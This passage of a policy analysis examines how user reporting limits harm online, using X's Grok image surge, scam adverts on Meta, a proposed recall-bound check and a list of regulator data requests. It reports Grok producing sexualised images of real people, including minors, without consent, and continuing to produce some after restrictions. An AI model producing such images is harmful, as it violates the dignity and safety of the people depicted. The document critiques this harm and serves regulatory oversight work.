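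The lower estimate is 200,000 sexualised images a day. If people had reported 20% of them, X would have had 40,000 cases a day to decide. In the second half of 2025, it took about 2,100 actions a day after legal notices from the EU. This comparison is rough because Grok's images came from all over the world and X also handles complaints under its own rules. At one minute per case, 40,000 cases would need about 95 full-time reviewers. A large company could find that many, but would be unlikely to do so within a week.

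Even with enough reviewers, reports couldn't have done much. If the images lost attention as fast as a typical tweet, a decision two hours after posting would have prevented about 6% of the views. The people in the pictures also had to find them before they could report them. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualised image of herself.

There seems to be no public count of the reports X received during those days or of what it did with them. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson said that the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts, and would treat people who asked Grok for illegal content like people who upload it. After X restricted Grok, the CCDH found 29% of the sexualised images of minors still online, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. X may have removed the others, or users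 may have deleted them, and most had probably received most of their views by then.

Changes to Grok did far more. On 8 January X limited image creation to users who pay for some premium features, and the number of images fell considerably. Futurism noted that paying users could still undress people in images. About a week later X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to produce sexual content in private.

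These changes reduce the number of harmful items rather than improve any factor in the formula. Nobody has to find, report or judge the pictures that Grok no longer makes. This was possible because X and Grok belong to the same company and one account was posting everything. X couldn't have done the same for pictures that people made with someone else's software.

The formula also leaves out the use of reports to show that something has gone wrong. A few hundred upheld reports about pictures from one account would have been enough to reveal the pattern, even though removing those pictures prevented little. At 200,000 sexualised images a day, restricting Grok one day earlier would have prevented more images than reviewers could have removed in weeks.

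#### The EU's response

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, and whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment beforehand. These duties apply to very large platforms whether or not anyone has reported a picture.

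Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation began, she still described its outcome as yet to come.

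The EU has meanwhile banned AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, including systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban could apply to a general chatbot like Grok as well as to apps made for the purpose. On the day it took effect, the Commission was seeking information from Apple and Google about their measures against sexualised deepfakes, according to Kommersant's *Apple и Google обязали представить отчеты о борьбе с дипфейк-порно в ЕС* (2026).

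Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing the EU's existing ones. The X case partly supports her, because the duty to assess risks before launch was already in force when users began making undressed pictures of people. But a ban on the tool is easier to apply than a duty to assess risk, since a regulator can test whether a chatbot produces the pictures.

### Scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram

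An advert's views don't tail off as a post's do, because the advertiser pays for views until the advert stops. If a scam advert gets views at a steady rate for ten hours, a decision to remove it two hours after it starts prevents 80% of its views, and a decision after eleven hours prevents none.

Meta acted on nearly every report from the Lithuanian trusted flagger Debunk.org, but many of the reported adverts had probably ended before Meta acted. For those adverts, the share of views still to come was zero. The reports were still worthwhile because they led Meta to remove whole pages, which then couldn't run more adverts. The formula for single items doesn't count harm prevented in this way.

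In its preliminary findings against Meta, the European Commission refers to millions of scam adverts and billions of views, which suggests very roughly a thousand views per advert. If one viewer in 4,500 reports a scam, four out of five such adverts are never reported. The Commission found that Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual risk assessments, but that the risk remained largely unchanged. It also found that Meta had failed to adapt its measures to detect fake accounts that post scam adverts in bulk, and had given users inadequate tools to report them.

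The Commission's proposed remedies would affect different parts of the calculation. Letting people report many adverts at once would raise the share reported, and better training for reviewers would raise the chance of a correct decision. Verifying who is behind an advert would reduce the number of scams that reach people. Verification looks the most promising because it doesn't depend on a victim recognising the scam in time. The findings are not a final decision, and Meta can still respond to them.

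### A check that needs no sample

Agarwal and colleagues, the Meta employees who treat upheld reports as a minimum count of misses, turn that count into an upper limit on recall, without the large sample of posts that measuring recall normally requires:

highest possible recall = automatic removals ÷ (automatic removals + upheld reports)

If software removes one million items and the platform removes another 140,000 only after somebody reports them, the software's recall is at most 87.7%, even if every automatic removal was correct. A platform that had promised 95% recall would have broken that promise. As a rule of thumb, a 95% target is out of reach once upheld reports exceed about 5.3% of automatic removals.

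Some upheld reports may not be real misses, such as when the platform removed a lawful post to placate a complainant. With the numbers in this example, more than 62% of upheld reports would have to be mistaken before the 95% target became possible again.

It depends on several assumptions:

- Both counts cover the same kind of content, the same market and language, and the same period.
- The platform counts each item once for each type of harm, however many people reported it.
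- The reviewer applied the same rules to the same evidence that the software had.
- The removals include everything the platform took down by any route, because leaving some out would make the limit too low.
- The platform set its target in advance and meant it to apply to that period.

The third assumption excludes many reports about synthetic content. If a woman reports that she never consented to a picture, the software didn't have that evidence, so the removal doesn't count as the software's miss. The estimate that Snapchat's software finds about a third of the violations Snapchat acts on uses similar arithmetic. But Snap's published figures mix posts with accounts and can include several actions for one violation, so they don't meet the conditions either.

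Agarwal and colleagues present the method only as theory, and nobody has tested it on real data. It can show that a platform missed its target but never that it met one. Its upper limit on recall can also be far above the true figure. In the example with normal volume, suppose software correctly removes 15,000 items a day and misses 5,000, so its recall is 75%. Users report 1,000 of the missed items and reviewers uphold 800 reports. The method then puts recall at no more than 94.9%, just low enough to show that a platform that promised 95% missed its target.

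With ten times the content and the same reviewers, the software removes 150,000 items and reviewers uphold 960 reports, even if they take the newest reports first. The limit rises to 99.4%, although the software still misses a quarter of all violations. An overloaded platform upholds too few reports for the check to work, and a platform that wrongly rejects reports also gets an inflated limit. The check is therefore useful only together with the size of the backlog and an independent review of rejected reports.

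### Figures a regulator should request

The EU's reporting template already requires platforms to state the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated removals and how they calculated them. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules don't define accuracy. A platform can therefore calculate it as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed, and then raise the figure by granting fewer appeals.

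The public database records when a user posted an item and when the platform restricted it, but not when someone first reported it. Truong and colleagues want platforms to add that date and a measure of how many people saw the item. Outsiders could then separate how long an item went unnoticed from how long it waited in the queue.

For each main type of harm and each language, a regulator could ask for:

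- the number of distinct items that users reported each day, the number of decisions, and the backlog at the end of the day;
- the times of posting, first report and decision;
- the number of views at the first report, at the decision and a week later;
- upheld reports and reversed removals, matched to the period of the original decisions;
- targets for precision and recall, with the date on which the platform set them;
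- the verdicts of independent reviewers on a random sample of rejected reports and of posts that nobody reported;
- for a platform with its own AI generator, the number of images it posts each day and the risk assessment from before its launch.

The times and the views supply the third factor in the formula, and the sample of rejected reports shows how often reviewers wrongly leave harmful items up. The share of harmful items that people report is the hardest figure to obtain, because reviewers must search unreported posts for violations. A regulator could limit this work by sampling posts with many views, which would also give a better estimate of how many views go to harmful posts that nobody reports.

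Comparing what users report with what software detects might be a cheaper way to estimate the total number of violations, but the estimate would be too low. The method assumes that users and software catch violations independently, so that the overlap between them indicates how many both missed. Agarwal and colleagues reject a similar estimate that compares audits with appeals, because obvious mistakes are likely to turn up in both. Users and software are likewise both likely to catch obvious violations, so their overlap would be larger than the method assumes.

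Daily figures are more useful than the half-yearly totals that platforms publish now, because a nine-day surge almost disappears in a six-month average. The regulator could start with X's figures for 31 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, which would show how many people reported Grok's pictures, how long they waited for a decision and how many views each picture had by then.
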